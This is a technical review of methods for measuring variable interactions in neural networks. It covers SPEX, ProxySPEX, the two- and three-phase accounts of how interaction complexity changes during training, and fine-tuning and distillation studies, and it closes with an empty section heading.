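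*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) develops Integrated Hessians, which uses derivatives to measure interactions between pairs of variables. The method extends Integrated Gradients, which adds up each variable's contribution along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. Integrated Hessians repeats this procedure on those contributions to find how much of one variable's contribution depends on another. For the product x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives each variable ½. Integrated Hessians leaves each variable ¼ and assigns the remaining ½ to the interaction, whereas the AND calculation assigns the entire output of 1 to the interaction.

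Janizek and colleagues replace a network's piecewise-linear units with smooth approximations to get usable mixed derivatives, so the measurement applies to a slightly different network. The method also measures only pairwise interactions, which limits its use for studying when more complex ones emerge.

### Estimating interactions in long inputs

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) estimates Walsh coefficients for inputs with over a thousand variables, far too many to test every mask. The method works only if few coefficients are large and the large ones belong to small sets.

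SPEX chooses masks that pool the unknown coefficients into groups, so that a short calculation on the outputs gives the sum of each group. If large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one large coefficient. To find which set of variables that coefficient belongs to, SPEX runs the network again with certain variables switched between visible and masked. Each switch reverses the coefficient's sign if the set contains an odd number of the switched variables, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. An error-correcting code corrects for interference from smaller coefficients. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient from the other groups that contain it and searches again. In these experiments, the code limits the search to sets of up to about five variables.

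In the main experiments, SPEX needs 21,504 runs of the network for 12 to 36 variables and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000. Testing every mask is cheaper for up to 14 variables. Kang and colleagues measured accuracy on 10,000 random masks per input. For film reviews scored by DistilBERT, a small language model, they compared SPEX with LIME, which here fits only single-word effects:

| Words in review | R² of SPEX | R² of LIME | Average number of coefficients found by SPEX |
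|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 370 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 118 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 100 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |

On two question-answering datasets, R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.87. SPEX finds fewer coefficients for longer reviews, but the fit is also worse. SPEX may be missing more of the weak interactions, so the lower count doesn't show that the model uses fewer interactions overall.

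Kang and colleagues choose the Walsh basis because it resists noise, then convert the result to AND effects. The conversion multiplies errors by 2^|S|, however, so an error of 0.01 in the coefficient of a five-variable set adds 0.32 to the error in its AND effect. Long inputs add another difficulty, because random masks leave about half the words visible, while the AND effect of a pair depends on the network's response to almost empty inputs. A high R² on random masks is therefore weak evidence that the fit is accurate for those inputs.

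### Fewer runs, with stronger assumptions

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of language model runs about tenfold for the same accuracy. It runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Walsh coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the accuracy of the full set. For n variables, the method uses between 2n·log₂(n) and 8n·log₂(n) runs, so an input of 100 words needs at most about 5,300.

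The trees work well when interactions are hierarchical, meaning that subsets of an important set of variables are also important. Butler and colleagues tested for this hierarchy on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, sentiment analysis and image captioning. They took the sets with the largest Walsh coefficients and removed one variable at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting sets also had coefficients among the largest. The trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random five-variable parities, which have no such hierarchy.

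This hierarchy also depends on the basis. The snout would pass the test perfectly because all its subsets have Walsh coefficients of equal size, even though none of its smaller subsets has an AND effect. A model could therefore reach the high rate either by building complex interactions out of simpler ones or by detecting several variables together and doing nothing when any is missing.

ProxySPEX measures the interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the model they imitate. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) add a correction based on the trees' prediction errors. Their method, ProxySHAP, also extracts interactions from deep trees much faster, and they report lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. But the correction can make complex interactions less accurate. For interactions among k ≥ 2 of n variables,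 the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 variables. For longer inputs, the number of runs should greatly exceed n^(k−1), which is 10,000 for sets of three among 100 variables.

Searching for AND effects directly avoids the 2ᵏ Walsh coefficients of each AND. In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) mask groups of variables and use the change in output to find the total effect of all sets that overlap each group. They discard any branch of the search whose total is zero. For s non-zero effects of order at most d, the number of queries grows only in proportion to s·d·log(n/d). The method requires that no combination of non-zero effects cancels out, a condition that can easily fail in language. If "good" raises a score by 1 unless "not"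 is present, "good" has an effect of 1 and the pair has an effect of −1, so they cancel. The method was tested on simulated queries to real networks of circuits and metabolic reactions, not on neural networks.

### Using these methods during training

No published study seems to have applied SPEX, ProxySPEX or ProxySHAP to a series of training checkpoints. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) recommends SPEX and ProxySPEX as practical tools for large language models. It also notes that studying how interactions evolve during fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) typically requires only an estimate of their distribution, not a complete list. The computation would be manageable for a small model. With ProxySPEX's largest budget, 50 inputs of 100 words at 20 checkpoints would take about 5.3 million model runs, compared with about a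 million for testing every mask of ten variables.

*Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022) computed complete Walsh spectra for small sets of variables and found that they became sparser during training. If larger networks behave similarly, SPEX would be least accurate at early checkpoints, where its sparsity assumption fits worst. ProxySPEX could also miss a complex interaction until simpler interactions among some of the same variables appear, which would exaggerate any tendency of the network to learn simple interactions first. To distinguish changes in the network from changes in estimation quality, researchers would need to report R² at every checkpoint and test ProxySPEX on known non-hierarchical functions.

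## How the mix of simple and complex interactions shifts during training

In May 2024, Zhang, Li and colleagues added up the sizes of the AND and OR effects of each order at successive checkpoints and described two phases. Untrained networks had mostly middle-order interactions. In the first phase, training reduced these until little but the simplest interactions remained. In the second, it added increasingly complex ones. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments later that year. The measurement method could account for some of this pattern, which is a greater problem for the first phase than for the second.

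### The two phases

The 2024 experiments cover images, text and three-dimensional scans. Ren and colleagues tested nine pairings of network and dataset. They trained AlexNet and two VGG networks, all convolutional image classifiers, on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), photographs of birds (CUB-200-2011) and 50 of the 200 categories in a varied image collection (Tiny-ImageNet). They also trained two small BERT models to judge the sentiment of sentences, and DGCNN, a network for scans, to recognize objects. Training lasted 256 epochs (passes through the training examples), or 512 for DGCNN. Zhang, Li and colleagues used similar networks and data, plus an older image classifier called LeNet, and trained for 512 epochs.

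At each checkpoint, Ren and colleagues added up the absolute values of all salient AND and OR effects of each order and averaged these sums over the test inputs. They then divided each order's result by the average across orders. With ten variables, the ten normalized strengths always add up to 10, so each one gives an order's share of the total, not its absolute size. Zhang, Li and colleagues define strength as a sum without this normalization, and they keep positive and negative effects separate.

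Before training, interaction strength peaks at the middle orders and falls towards the lowest orders and order 10, a shape Ren and colleagues compare to a spindle. In the first phase, the middle and high orders shrink towards zero while the low orders grow. In the second phase, the network gains interactions of gradually increasing order. The length of each phase varies somewhat with the architecture. The plots show only a few checkpoints per network, and the whole first phase falls between two neighbouring ones, so they give little detail about how it unfolds.

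The gap between test loss and training loss stays small during the first phase and widens in the second. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that networks begin to learn overfitted features shortly after the second phase begins, while useful features continue to form and test accuracy is still rising. Ren and colleagues also derive the second phase from a regression model with shrinking noise, but the phases could occur even if that model does not explain them.

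### Why the middle orders dominate at first

Ten variables form 252 sets of five, more than of any other size. If the effects had the same typical magnitude at every order (the number of variables in a set), their total at each order would be proportional to the number of sets, so it would be largest at order five.

Zhang, Li and colleagues prove this for random effects. They assume that an untrained network's effects are noise, and that every effect comes from the same normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Half of the effects at each order should then be positive. The average absolute value of such an effect is σ√(2/π), so the expected sum of the positive effects at order k is

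C(n,k) · ½ · σ√(2/π) = C(n,k) · σ/√(2π)

where C(n,k) is the number of sets of k variables. The negative effects have the same expected sum with the opposite sign. (The paper has √(σ/2π) in place of σ/√(2π), apparently a slip, but the shape is the same.) For ten variables, strength peaks at order 5, at about 25 times its value at order 1.

The weak point is the assumption that effects are equally variable at every order. Researchers calculate the effects from the network's outputs, so it is more natural to start from noise in the outputs. If that noise were independent, the total strength at order k would be proportional to C(n,k) · 2^(k/2), which peaks at order 6, as calculated earlier. Ren and colleagues use this kind of noise in their theory of training but rely on the equal-variance proof for the starting shape, even though the same noise cannot satisfy both assumptions.

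But real outputs are probably correlated. Suppose two masked outputs have correlation ρ if their masks differ in one variable, ρ² if they differ in two, and so on. The difference between two outputs with variance s² and correlation ρ has variance (2 − 2ρ)s². Each further variable in an interaction multiplies the variance by 2 − 2ρ, so an effect of order k has standard deviation s(2 − 2ρ)^(k/2). The table gives this standard deviation times the number of sets, with s = 1.

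| Order | Independent outputs (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 90 | 45 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 339 | 120 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 840 | 210 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 1,426 | 252 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1,680 | 210 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 1,358 | 120 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 720 | 45 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 226 | 10 | under 0.1 |
| 10 | 32 | 1 | under 0.1 |

A correlation of 0.5 gives exactly the equal variances that Zhang, Li and colleagues assume. At 0.9 the peak moves down to order 3, and at 0.99 order 1 is the strongest. A network that responded smoothly enough to masking would therefore start with mostly simple interactions, so the reported spindle shows that the outputs of untrained networks are fairly irregular from one mask to the next. It is not evidence that these networks contain meaningful patterns of five or six variables, and Ren and colleagues describe the initial interactions as random and irrelevant to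 the task.

These figures apply only to AND effects. The search that divides outputs between AND and OR effects favours small totals and allows small errors, so it probably changes the shape that noise produces. A direct check would be to shuffle a network's 1,024 outputs among the masks and repeat the whole extraction. Shuffling keeps the output values but destroys their connection with the variables. If an untrained network's distribution matched the shuffled one, its shape would come from the method, not the network.

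Dividing each total by the number of sets would also help by separating the typical size of an effect from the number of effects. Equal-variance noise would then give a flat line. Independent output noise would give a line that rises from 1.4 at order 1 to 32 at order 10, with no peak in the middle.

### Fading without removal

Ren and colleagues say that the network "removes" its initial middle- and high-order interactions in the first phase. Their measurements do not prove this, because complex interactions could fade from the plots without becoming weaker.

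Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained network's masked outputs are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The absolute values of its AND effects add up to about 5.4, and effects of order 4 or above make up 93% of that. The total is thousands of times larger than the typical change in output because the positive and negative effects almost cancel. Training then adds single-variable effects whose absolute values add up to 10 and leaves the noise unchanged.

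After normalization, the share of orders 4 and above falls from 93% to 33% only because the overall total has grown. The salience threshold, which is 3% of the average change in output, then lowers the measured share to practically zero. If the average change grows from about 0.001 to 5, the threshold rises from about 0.00003 to 0.15. Training has not removed any of the noise, but almost all of it now falls below the threshold, because even the order-10 effect, typically the largest of the noise effects, has a standard deviation of only 0.032.

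The plain sums that Zhang, Li and colleagues define avoid the first of these problems but not the second, since Ren and colleagues say they took their relative threshold from that work. The first phase is still meaningful in the example. Once the single-variable effects are large, the old noise hardly influences the output, and it is reasonable to say the network now relies mainly on simple interactions. It remains uncertain whether training weakens the complex interactions or only makes the simple ones much larger than them.

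The second phase is harder to explain away. Output values grow greatly during training, and if both the total strength of interactions and the share from complex ones increase, complex interactions must be getting stronger in absolute terms. For example, if their share rises from 10% to 30% while the total doubles from 20 to 40, their strength rises from 2 to 12. Complex interactions must also be large enough to pass a rising threshold.

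Part of the late growth may still be noise, if a network's outputs become more irregular as it fits its training examples. Independent noise would strengthen the middle orders most, and all at the same time. A steady progression from low orders to higher ones would therefore count against this explanation, but the plots contain too few checkpoints to confirm one. Publishing the raw totals, with the same threshold for all checkpoints, would resolve most of the uncertainty about both phases.

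### The alignment with the loss gap

Zhang, Li and colleagues set the boundary between the first and second phases at the epoch when the loss gap began to increase, so the second phase and the widening of the gap have to begin together. They present this timing as a separate finding that supports the two phases, but it partly follows from where they set the boundary.

Their claim is still partly testable, since complex interactions could have started to grow long before the gap did. Instead, they report that just before the marked epoch, most of the networks had lost their high-order interactions and had only the lowest orders left. On their project page, Zhang, Li and colleagues call the gap only "roughly aligned" with the two phases, which fits the evidence better than a claim of exact alignment would.

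Ren and colleagues give no numerical rule for the boundary between the phases, so readers have to identify it by eye from the plots. They also report no error bars, so it is unclear how far the boundary would move if someone trained the same network again from different random parameters. A stricter test would locate the turning point from the interactions alone, by calculating the average order at each checkpoint, weighted by strength, and finding the epoch where it is lowest. One could then compare that epoch with the one at which the loss gap first exceeds an amount chosen in advance. For scale, independent output noise with ten variables would have an average order of 5.9, while a network with 80% of its strength at order 1 and 20% at order 2 would have an average of 1.2.

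Some of the training conditions probably make the second phase more pronounced. To increase overfitting, Ren and colleagues gave random labels to 1% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5% in the bird dataset. A network can fit a wrongly labelled image only by learning something specific to that image. They also kept the learning rate (the size of the training steps) constant, whereas many training recipes reduce it over time. The wrong labels cannot fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared on Tiny-ImageNet, the sentences and the scans, where they added no wrong labels.

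The gap between training and test loss can widen even as a network's predictions on new data improve. If training loss falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while test loss falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the gap doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Ren and colleagues make the same point, noting that a network simultaneously learns useful features, which lower both losses, and overfitted features, which widen the gap. The start of the second phase is therefore a poor signal for when to stop training.

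### A proposed third phase

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, try to separate the useful part of the later growth from the rest. They train a comparison model on the test examples and count an interaction as generalizable if it is also salient there with the same sign. At each checkpoint, they then calculate what fraction of the total salient strength is generalizable. They describe three phases:

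| Stage | Interactions | Do they generalize? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Mostly middle orders | Mostly not | Training has not begun |
| Phase 1 | Complex ones fade, simple ones grow | New ones often do | Gap stays small |
| Phase 2 | Simple and complex ones both grow | New ones do so less and less | Test loss falls more slowly than training loss |
| Phase 3 | Only complex ones grow | New ones rarely do | Training loss falls, test loss is flat or rising |

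Phase 1 matches the first phase of the 2024 account. Phases 2 and 3 divide its second phase into a period when complex interactions still help somewhat on new data and a later one when they provide almost no benefit. This division could explain why test accuracy continues to rise after the loss gap has begun to widen. The new scheme does not add another reversal in the mix of orders.

The generalizable fraction that He and colleagues track is an imprecise way to tell where the second phase ends and the third begins, because it covers all the interactions present and not just the new ones. Suppose that 14 out of a total strength of 20 is generalizable, and the network then adds another 4, of which only 1 is. The fraction falls from 70% to about 63%, although just 25% of the new strength is generalizable. He and colleagues give no numerical rule for the boundary, and if the decline is gradual,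 any choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The preprint is also unfinished. It refers to a proof in "Appendix xx", and its introduction says it was released only for citation. The conclusion says the experiments include no model with more than a billion parameters, but the text lists results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved why the three phases occur. For now, the third phase is best treated as a plausible refinement of the two-phase account.

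### Repeating the experiment

In the most recent repetition, from August 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou trained a VGG-16 network on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs and followed its interactions on 200 images, one from each category. After eight epochs, most of the interaction strength was at orders 1 and 2. Middle- and high-order interactions weakened early in training and then strengthened steadily as the network overfitted.

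Ren and colleagues had already studied the same architecture on part of the same dataset, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether the pattern extends to other kinds of network. It is more useful as a test of the measurement. It uses the newer extraction procedure and selects the most strongly activated blocks of a coarser grid instead of drawing patches at random. The variables therefore cover about 40% of the grid instead of 16%, leaving fewer blocks as a permanent background. The two phases still appeared, so they do not depend on one particular choice of patches.

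The strengths are again normalized, and the threshold again depends on the size of the outputs, so the repetition does not show whether complex interactions weaken in absolute terms during the first phase. It also covers only one network on one dataset.

Quanshi Zhang is an author of all four papers, and the reference list of the 2026 paper includes no replication by another group. The papers' agreement is evidence that the pattern is repeatable with this family of methods, but the researchers share definitions and most conventions for measuring interactions.

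## Which individual interactions are kept, dropped, reversed or added

The total interaction strength at each order can stay the same while the interactions behind it change completely. Suppose a network has an effect of 2 for one pair of words and 0 for another, and at a later checkpoint these effects are 0 and 2. The total for order 2 is the same at both checkpoints. A reversal from 2 to −2 would also leave the total unchanged, because the totals use absolute values. Two studies from Quanshi Zhang's group track individual interactions in networks trained from scratch and in language models during fine-tuning.

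### Ten directions in place of the input

Jie Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, trained small networks on tables, sentences, images and computer-made three-dimensional shapes. (Qihan Ren led the 2024 study of the two phases.) They expected the interactions among pixels or words to differ too much between checkpoints to summarize briefly, so they looked for a small set of variables that every checkpoint could share. They took these variables from a layer about halfway through the network.

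For a given input, they record the layer's output, a long list of numbers called a feature vector, at each checkpoint. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these vectors vary most, and the ten strongest directions become the variables. The feature vector at checkpoint k is

f(k) = f̄ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₀ + ε

where f̄ is the input's average feature vector over all checkpoints, f₁ to f₁₀ are the parts along the ten directions, and ε is a small remainder that they ignore. To mask a component, they replace it with the value it takes when the network receives the average training input. The later layers run on all 1,024 combinations, and the usual AND-OR search does the rest. The cost no longer depends on the size of the input.

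The printed formula for the output is p/(1 − p), the odds of the correct category, but the group's other papers use the logarithm of the odds. The formula may be a misprint. If it is not, a rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise the output from 99 to 999, and small gains in confidence late in training would dominate every interaction's history.

The drawback of the shared variables is that their components are not parts of the input. If the first half of a network has already combined a dog's nose, tongue and cheek into one direction, the snout is a single component, and an order-3 interaction among patches becomes an order-1 effect. Conversely, one patch can influence several components, so an interaction among components may involve only one patch. Interaction orders in this study are therefore not comparable with those in the studies of the two phases.

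The interactions also depend on the exact directions of the components. If the output is the product of two components, y₁y₂, rotating both directions by 45 degrees rewrites it as (u² − v²)/2, which has no interaction because each term contains only one variable. When two directions have nearly equal variances, leaving out a single checkpoint could rotate them. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their interactions mix meanings and are not equivalent to concepts a person would recognize. They map the image regions that influence each interaction by adding up the maps of its components, so the result cannot show what the components do jointly.

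### How well ten components describe the network

Ren and colleagues checked whether ten components are enough by running the networks without the remainder ε on 100 random samples from each of four datasets. Accuracy barely changed in most of the seven comparisons. The largest drop was from 0.95 to 0.90, for an eight-layer network on census data, and one network improved from 0.92 to 0.94. They conclude that the components represent most of what the network has learned.

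That conclusion is too strong, because the test keeps f̄ in place. f̄ is the average of the same input's feature vectors, and it may already contain enough information to classify the input. The test shows that freezing the other directions at their average loses little. Running the network on f̄ alone would show how much the ten components add.

Another test measured how many of the 2,048 AND and OR effects must be added, largest first, to come within 10% of the network's output. In 11 of 13 networks, fewer than 10% of the effects were enough, and the best case needed only 0.3%, or about six. The other two, both eight-layer networks for tabular data, needed about 20% and 31%. This count is optimistic because it stops the first time the running sum comes within 10% of the output. For example, if the effects are 5, −4 and 4 and the output is 5, the count is one, even though the second effect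 lowers the sum to 1 before the third brings it back to 5.

A stricter test checked how well the strongest 20, 40 or 60 effects matched the outputs on all masked versions of a feature vector. In the three examples shown (a census record, a photograph and a sentence), fewer than 60 effects matched the outputs well. However, the plotted errors are averages over 50 neighbouring masked versions, so errors of opposite sign could partly cancel.

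### Five kinds of history

Ren and colleagues sort interactions by multiplying each effect, I, by its slope, the rate at which it changes over the epochs. The slope of I² is twice this product, so a positive product means the effect is moving away from zero and a negative product means it is moving towards zero, whether the effect itself is positive or negative. The examples in the table are invented.

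| Type | Rule | Example over four checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Never moves towards zero | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Withdrawn | Moves away from zero until some epoch, then towards it | 0, 3, 2, 1 |
| Forgotten | Never moves away from zero | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Betraying | Has one sign until some epoch and the opposite sign afterwards | −1, −0.5, 1, 3 |
| Fluctuating | Effect and slope both swing around zero | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

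The rules for these five types overlap and don't cover every case, although Ren and colleagues say that all interactions fall naturally into them. A reliable interaction also satisfies the rule for withdrawn ones if the turning point is the last epoch. An interaction whose effect goes from 3 to 1, then to 2 and back to 3 during training satisfies none of the rules. Real effects also fluctuate, and the rules as stated include no tolerance for this, so a single small dip would disqualify an otherwise reliable interaction.

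For each input, Ren and colleagues chose the 100 interactions that reached the largest absolute effect at any point in training, so the selection includes strong interactions that later disappeared. The table gives the average number of each type. VGG-11 and the ResNets are image classifiers, and the CNN is a small convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews in the SST-2 dataset.

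| Type | VGG-11, MNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | CNN, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 44.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 | 33.4 | 4.0 | 33.6 |
| Withdrawn | 21.4 | 18.2 | 26.4 | 26.2 | 39.0 | 14.4 |
| Forgotten | 5.8 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 0.4 |
| Betraying | 20.8 | 12.6 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Fluctuating | 7.8 | 1.6 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 16.2 | 38.8 |

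In every network, at least half of the strongest interactions shrink, change sign or fluctuate at some stage, which totals by order could not show. These interactions do not necessarily disappear, because the types describe the direction of change and not an effect's final value. For example, an effect that rises to 5 and settles at 4.8 counts as withdrawn. Ren and colleagues note that only some withdrawn interactions return almost to zero.

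The reversals are also hard to interpret. An effect that starts at −0.01 because of the random initial parameters and grows to 3 is classed as "betraying", although the network has just learned it. Ren and colleagues attribute some betraying and withdrawn interactions to trial and error and others to a bad starting point, but the counts do not distinguish between these causes. They also group forgotten interactions with reliable ones as efficiently learned knowledge. But a forgotten interaction is strongest at the outset and only declines, so it looks more like a leftover from the starting parameters than something the network learned.

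ResNet-20 has fewer betraying and fluctuating interactions than VGG-11 on both CIFAR-10 (24 against 39) and MNIST (14 against 29). Ren and colleagues suggest that its residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, keep its features more stable. The two networks also differ in depth, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the residual connections. The data appear to matter too, with more reliable interactions for handwritten digits than for photographs. The very low figure for Tiny ImageNet comes from a different network, and the accuracy test did not cover it.

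Interactions among many components were mostly fluctuating or withdrawn. Ren and colleagues regard them as complex and unstable features, and regard all fluctuating interactions as noise in what the network has learned. Some of that noise could come from the measurement, because errors in the outputs have a larger effect on higher-order interactions and the AND-OR search can describe identical outputs in different ways. If the search alternated between two descriptions, a constant interaction would appear to fluctuate. Repeating the search several times at each checkpoint would give a lower limit on how much fluctuation can occur without any change in the network. This check would be most useful for the sentence classifier, where 39 of the 100 strongest interactions fluctuate.

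### Fine-tuning as a change in the set of interactions

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of a language model on prompts paired with the desired responses. The model starts with a full set of interactions, so researchers can ask which of them survive. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, published in May 2026, defines three types. Write Ω₀ for the set of salient interactions before fine-tuning and Ωₜ for the set after t steps, where a step is one update of the parameters. Then

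removed: Rₜ = Ω₀ ∖ Ωₜ
preserved: Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ ∩ Ωₜ, starting from P₀ = Ω₀
newly emerged: Eₜ = Ωₜ ∖ Pₜ

A preserved interaction must be salient at every measurement up to step t, while a removed one only has to be absent at step t. The table shows some unexpected results of these definitions, assuming measurements at steps 0, 500 and 1,000.

| When the interaction is salient | Type at step 1,000 |
|---|---|
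| All three steps | Preserved |
| All three steps, with its sign reversed | Preserved |
| Step 0 only | Removed |
| Step 1,000 only | Newly emerged |
| Steps 0 and 1,000 | Newly emerged |
| Step 500 only | None |

The scheme therefore cannot record a reversal, although reversals are among the most common changes in the networks trained from scratch. If the model loses an interaction and later regains it, the scheme counts it as new. The preserved set can never grow, and measuring more often can only shrink it. Suppose an interaction's true strength stays constant near the threshold, and each of 20 independent measurements has a 5% chance of putting it below. The chance that it still counts as preserved at the end is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the chance that it counts as newly emerged is 59%. This effect alone means that preserved interactions will tend to be strong ones.

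The researchers fine-tuned five models in seven runs. They trained Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with emotions. They also trained the two Qwen models on Unilaw-R1-Data, a set of legal questions. They trained Gemma 3 (4 billion) on Databricks-Dolly-15k, a set of about 15,000 instructions and responses written by people. All runs used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Each run lasted 30 epochs with 64 examples per step.

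All five models were instruction or chat versions, so their developers had already trained them to follow instructions. The experiments therefore show the effect of further fine-tuning on such models, and a model fresh from pretraining might have more to learn. The researchers also measured interactions only for the first token (a word or part of a word) of the correct response. That token may determine most of the answer when the task is to name an emotion, but it determines little of a long answer to a legal question.

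### The claim that useful fine-tuning ends early

Two ratios describe the quality of each set. The generalizable ratio, γ, is the fraction of the set's strength that it shares with a comparison model, as in the three-phase study. The uncancelled ratio, ρ, is the absolute value of the sum of the effects, divided by the sum of their absolute values. For example, effects of 3 and −2 give ρ = 1/5.

Most of the interactions that the models lost disappeared in the first stage, when few new ones appeared. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, and both ratios were close to zero for them. The preserved interactions were mostly simple, and γ was above 50% in most cases. The set of preserved interactions hardly changed after about 1,000 steps, but their effects grew stronger. Later training added many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled out, and the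 loss gap widened as these interactions grew. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning is useful mainly because it removes noise quickly, and that prolonging it mostly causes overfitting.

This order of removal and growth resembles the two phases that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 for networks trained from scratch, but the boundary at 1,000 steps may depend on the training setup. With 64 examples per step, 1,000 steps cover 64,000 examples, which is more than one pass through GoEmotions and more than four through Dolly. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that a "small number of training samples" is sufficient. Thirty passes through the same examples also make later overfitting likely.

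The learning rate may also affect when noise removal ends. It rose to its peak during the first tenth of training, a period known as warm-up. If a run used all 58,000 GoEmotions comments, it took about 27,000 steps, and warm-up lasted about 2,700. All of the noise removal would then fall within warm-up. Repeating the experiment with a different learning-rate schedule would show whether the end of noise removal depends on the number of examples, the number of steps or the learning rate.

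### Whether the later interactions are noise

A low γ could mean that an interaction is noise, or that it is correct knowledge of the task that the comparison model lacks. The study partly addresses this problem by fine-tuning the comparison model on the same data, so both models have a chance to learn the task. The study could still miss correct learning that takes a different form in each model.

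In the earlier example, "good" raises a score by 1 unless "not" is also present. Two different descriptions fit every score, each with one effect of 1 and one of −1. If the search chose a different description for each of two models, they could compute this function identically and still have no interaction in common. Then γ would be 0, and ρ would also be 0 because the effects cancel in both descriptions. Both measures would therefore have the values expected for pure noise, even though the models had learned the negation correctly.

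An interaction can also be wrongly counted as generalizable, because two models trained on the same mislabelled comment may both memorize it. For the legal data, the comparison models were the two Qwen2.5 models, which come from the same family and may have learned some of the same patterns in pretraining. Dolly had no comparison model, so γ covers only six of the seven runs.

Complex interactions are also less likely to match by chance. If two models each have five salient AND interactions of a given order, chosen at random from ten words, they will share on average 2.5 single-word effects but only 0.1 five-word effects. This explains part of the low γ of complex interactions, so their complexity and low γ are not independent signs of noise.

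In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a sense of how strict this kind of comparison is. They compared pairs of finished open-source models on the same prompts and predicted word. On average, a model shared 2 to 22 of its interactions with the other model and did not share 58 to 78. Newer models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3 had more in common than older ones such as BERT and Falcon, so γ depends on the choice of comparison model. The fine-tuning study used Llama 2, a 2023 model, as the comparison for three of its four models on GoEmotions. With a newer one, it might have confirmed more of the late interactions.

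For pairs of the more advanced models, Lou and colleagues attribute 61% to 77% of the prediction to shared interactions. They calculate this share from the net sums of the shared and unshared effects, and most of the unshared effects cancel. The share is therefore a poor measure of how much unshared interactions matter when some words are missing and the cancellation is incomplete.

The uncancelled ratio has a similar weakness, because it tends to fall as a set grows. If all effects had the same size and random signs, five of them would give an average ρ of 38%, and a hundred would give 8%. The fine-tuning study finds few new interactions early and many later, so some decline in ρ is to be expected even if their quality stays the same. (The plotted curves for new interactions also start at 100% by convention, since there are none before training.)

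In another test, the researchers predict the response's first token from one set of interactions at a time. Preserved interactions and those that emerged early gave a lower test loss than removed or late ones. But this prediction uses only the sum of the effects in the set. A sum of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95%, and a sum of zero to 50%. Any set whose effects cancel must therefore do poorly, so the test largely repeats what ρ already measures. Comparing the model's accuracy on unseen examples after 1,000 steps and at the end of training would be more informative.

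### Evidence from distillation

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check from another laboratory, at Tongji University in Shanghai, though co-author Wen Shen has also published with Quanshi Zhang. In knowledge distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The team trained GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA students on Dolly with six distillation methods and compared them with students that had ordinary supervised fine-tuning or no further training. They measured AND effects among 13 words of the instruction, using the probability of the whole correct response rather than that of its first token.

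The distilled students had sparser interactions than the untrained ones, but ordinary fine-tuning did not produce similar sparsity. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run, so they did not measure the fine-tuned students after prolonged overfitting. If fine-tuning generally helped mainly by removing noise, those checkpoints should be clearly sparser. However, the models are older and smaller than most of those in the May study, and without a series of checkpoints, the researchers could have missed a brief sparse stage.

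One of the six methods is a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the student trains on the teacher's responses instead of human-written ones. Wang and colleagues include it among the methods that increase sparsity, so whether fine-tuning removes interactions may depend as much on the training responses as on the procedure.

Wang and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that complex interactions are all noise. They counted interactions of five or more words as complex and checked how many of a student's strongest complex interactions were also among the teacher's strongest. Across methods, this overlap had an average correlation of 0.81 with the quality of the student's responses, against 0.34 for simple interactions. Closer imitation of the teacher could produce both the overlap and the better responses, so the correlation does not prove that complex interactions improve a student.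 In the same experiments, better students also tended to have sparser complex interactions, which suggests that a good student keeps a few of them and suppresses the rest.

The evidence is thus stronger for the early loss of many salient interactions than for the claim that nearly everything learned later is noise.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

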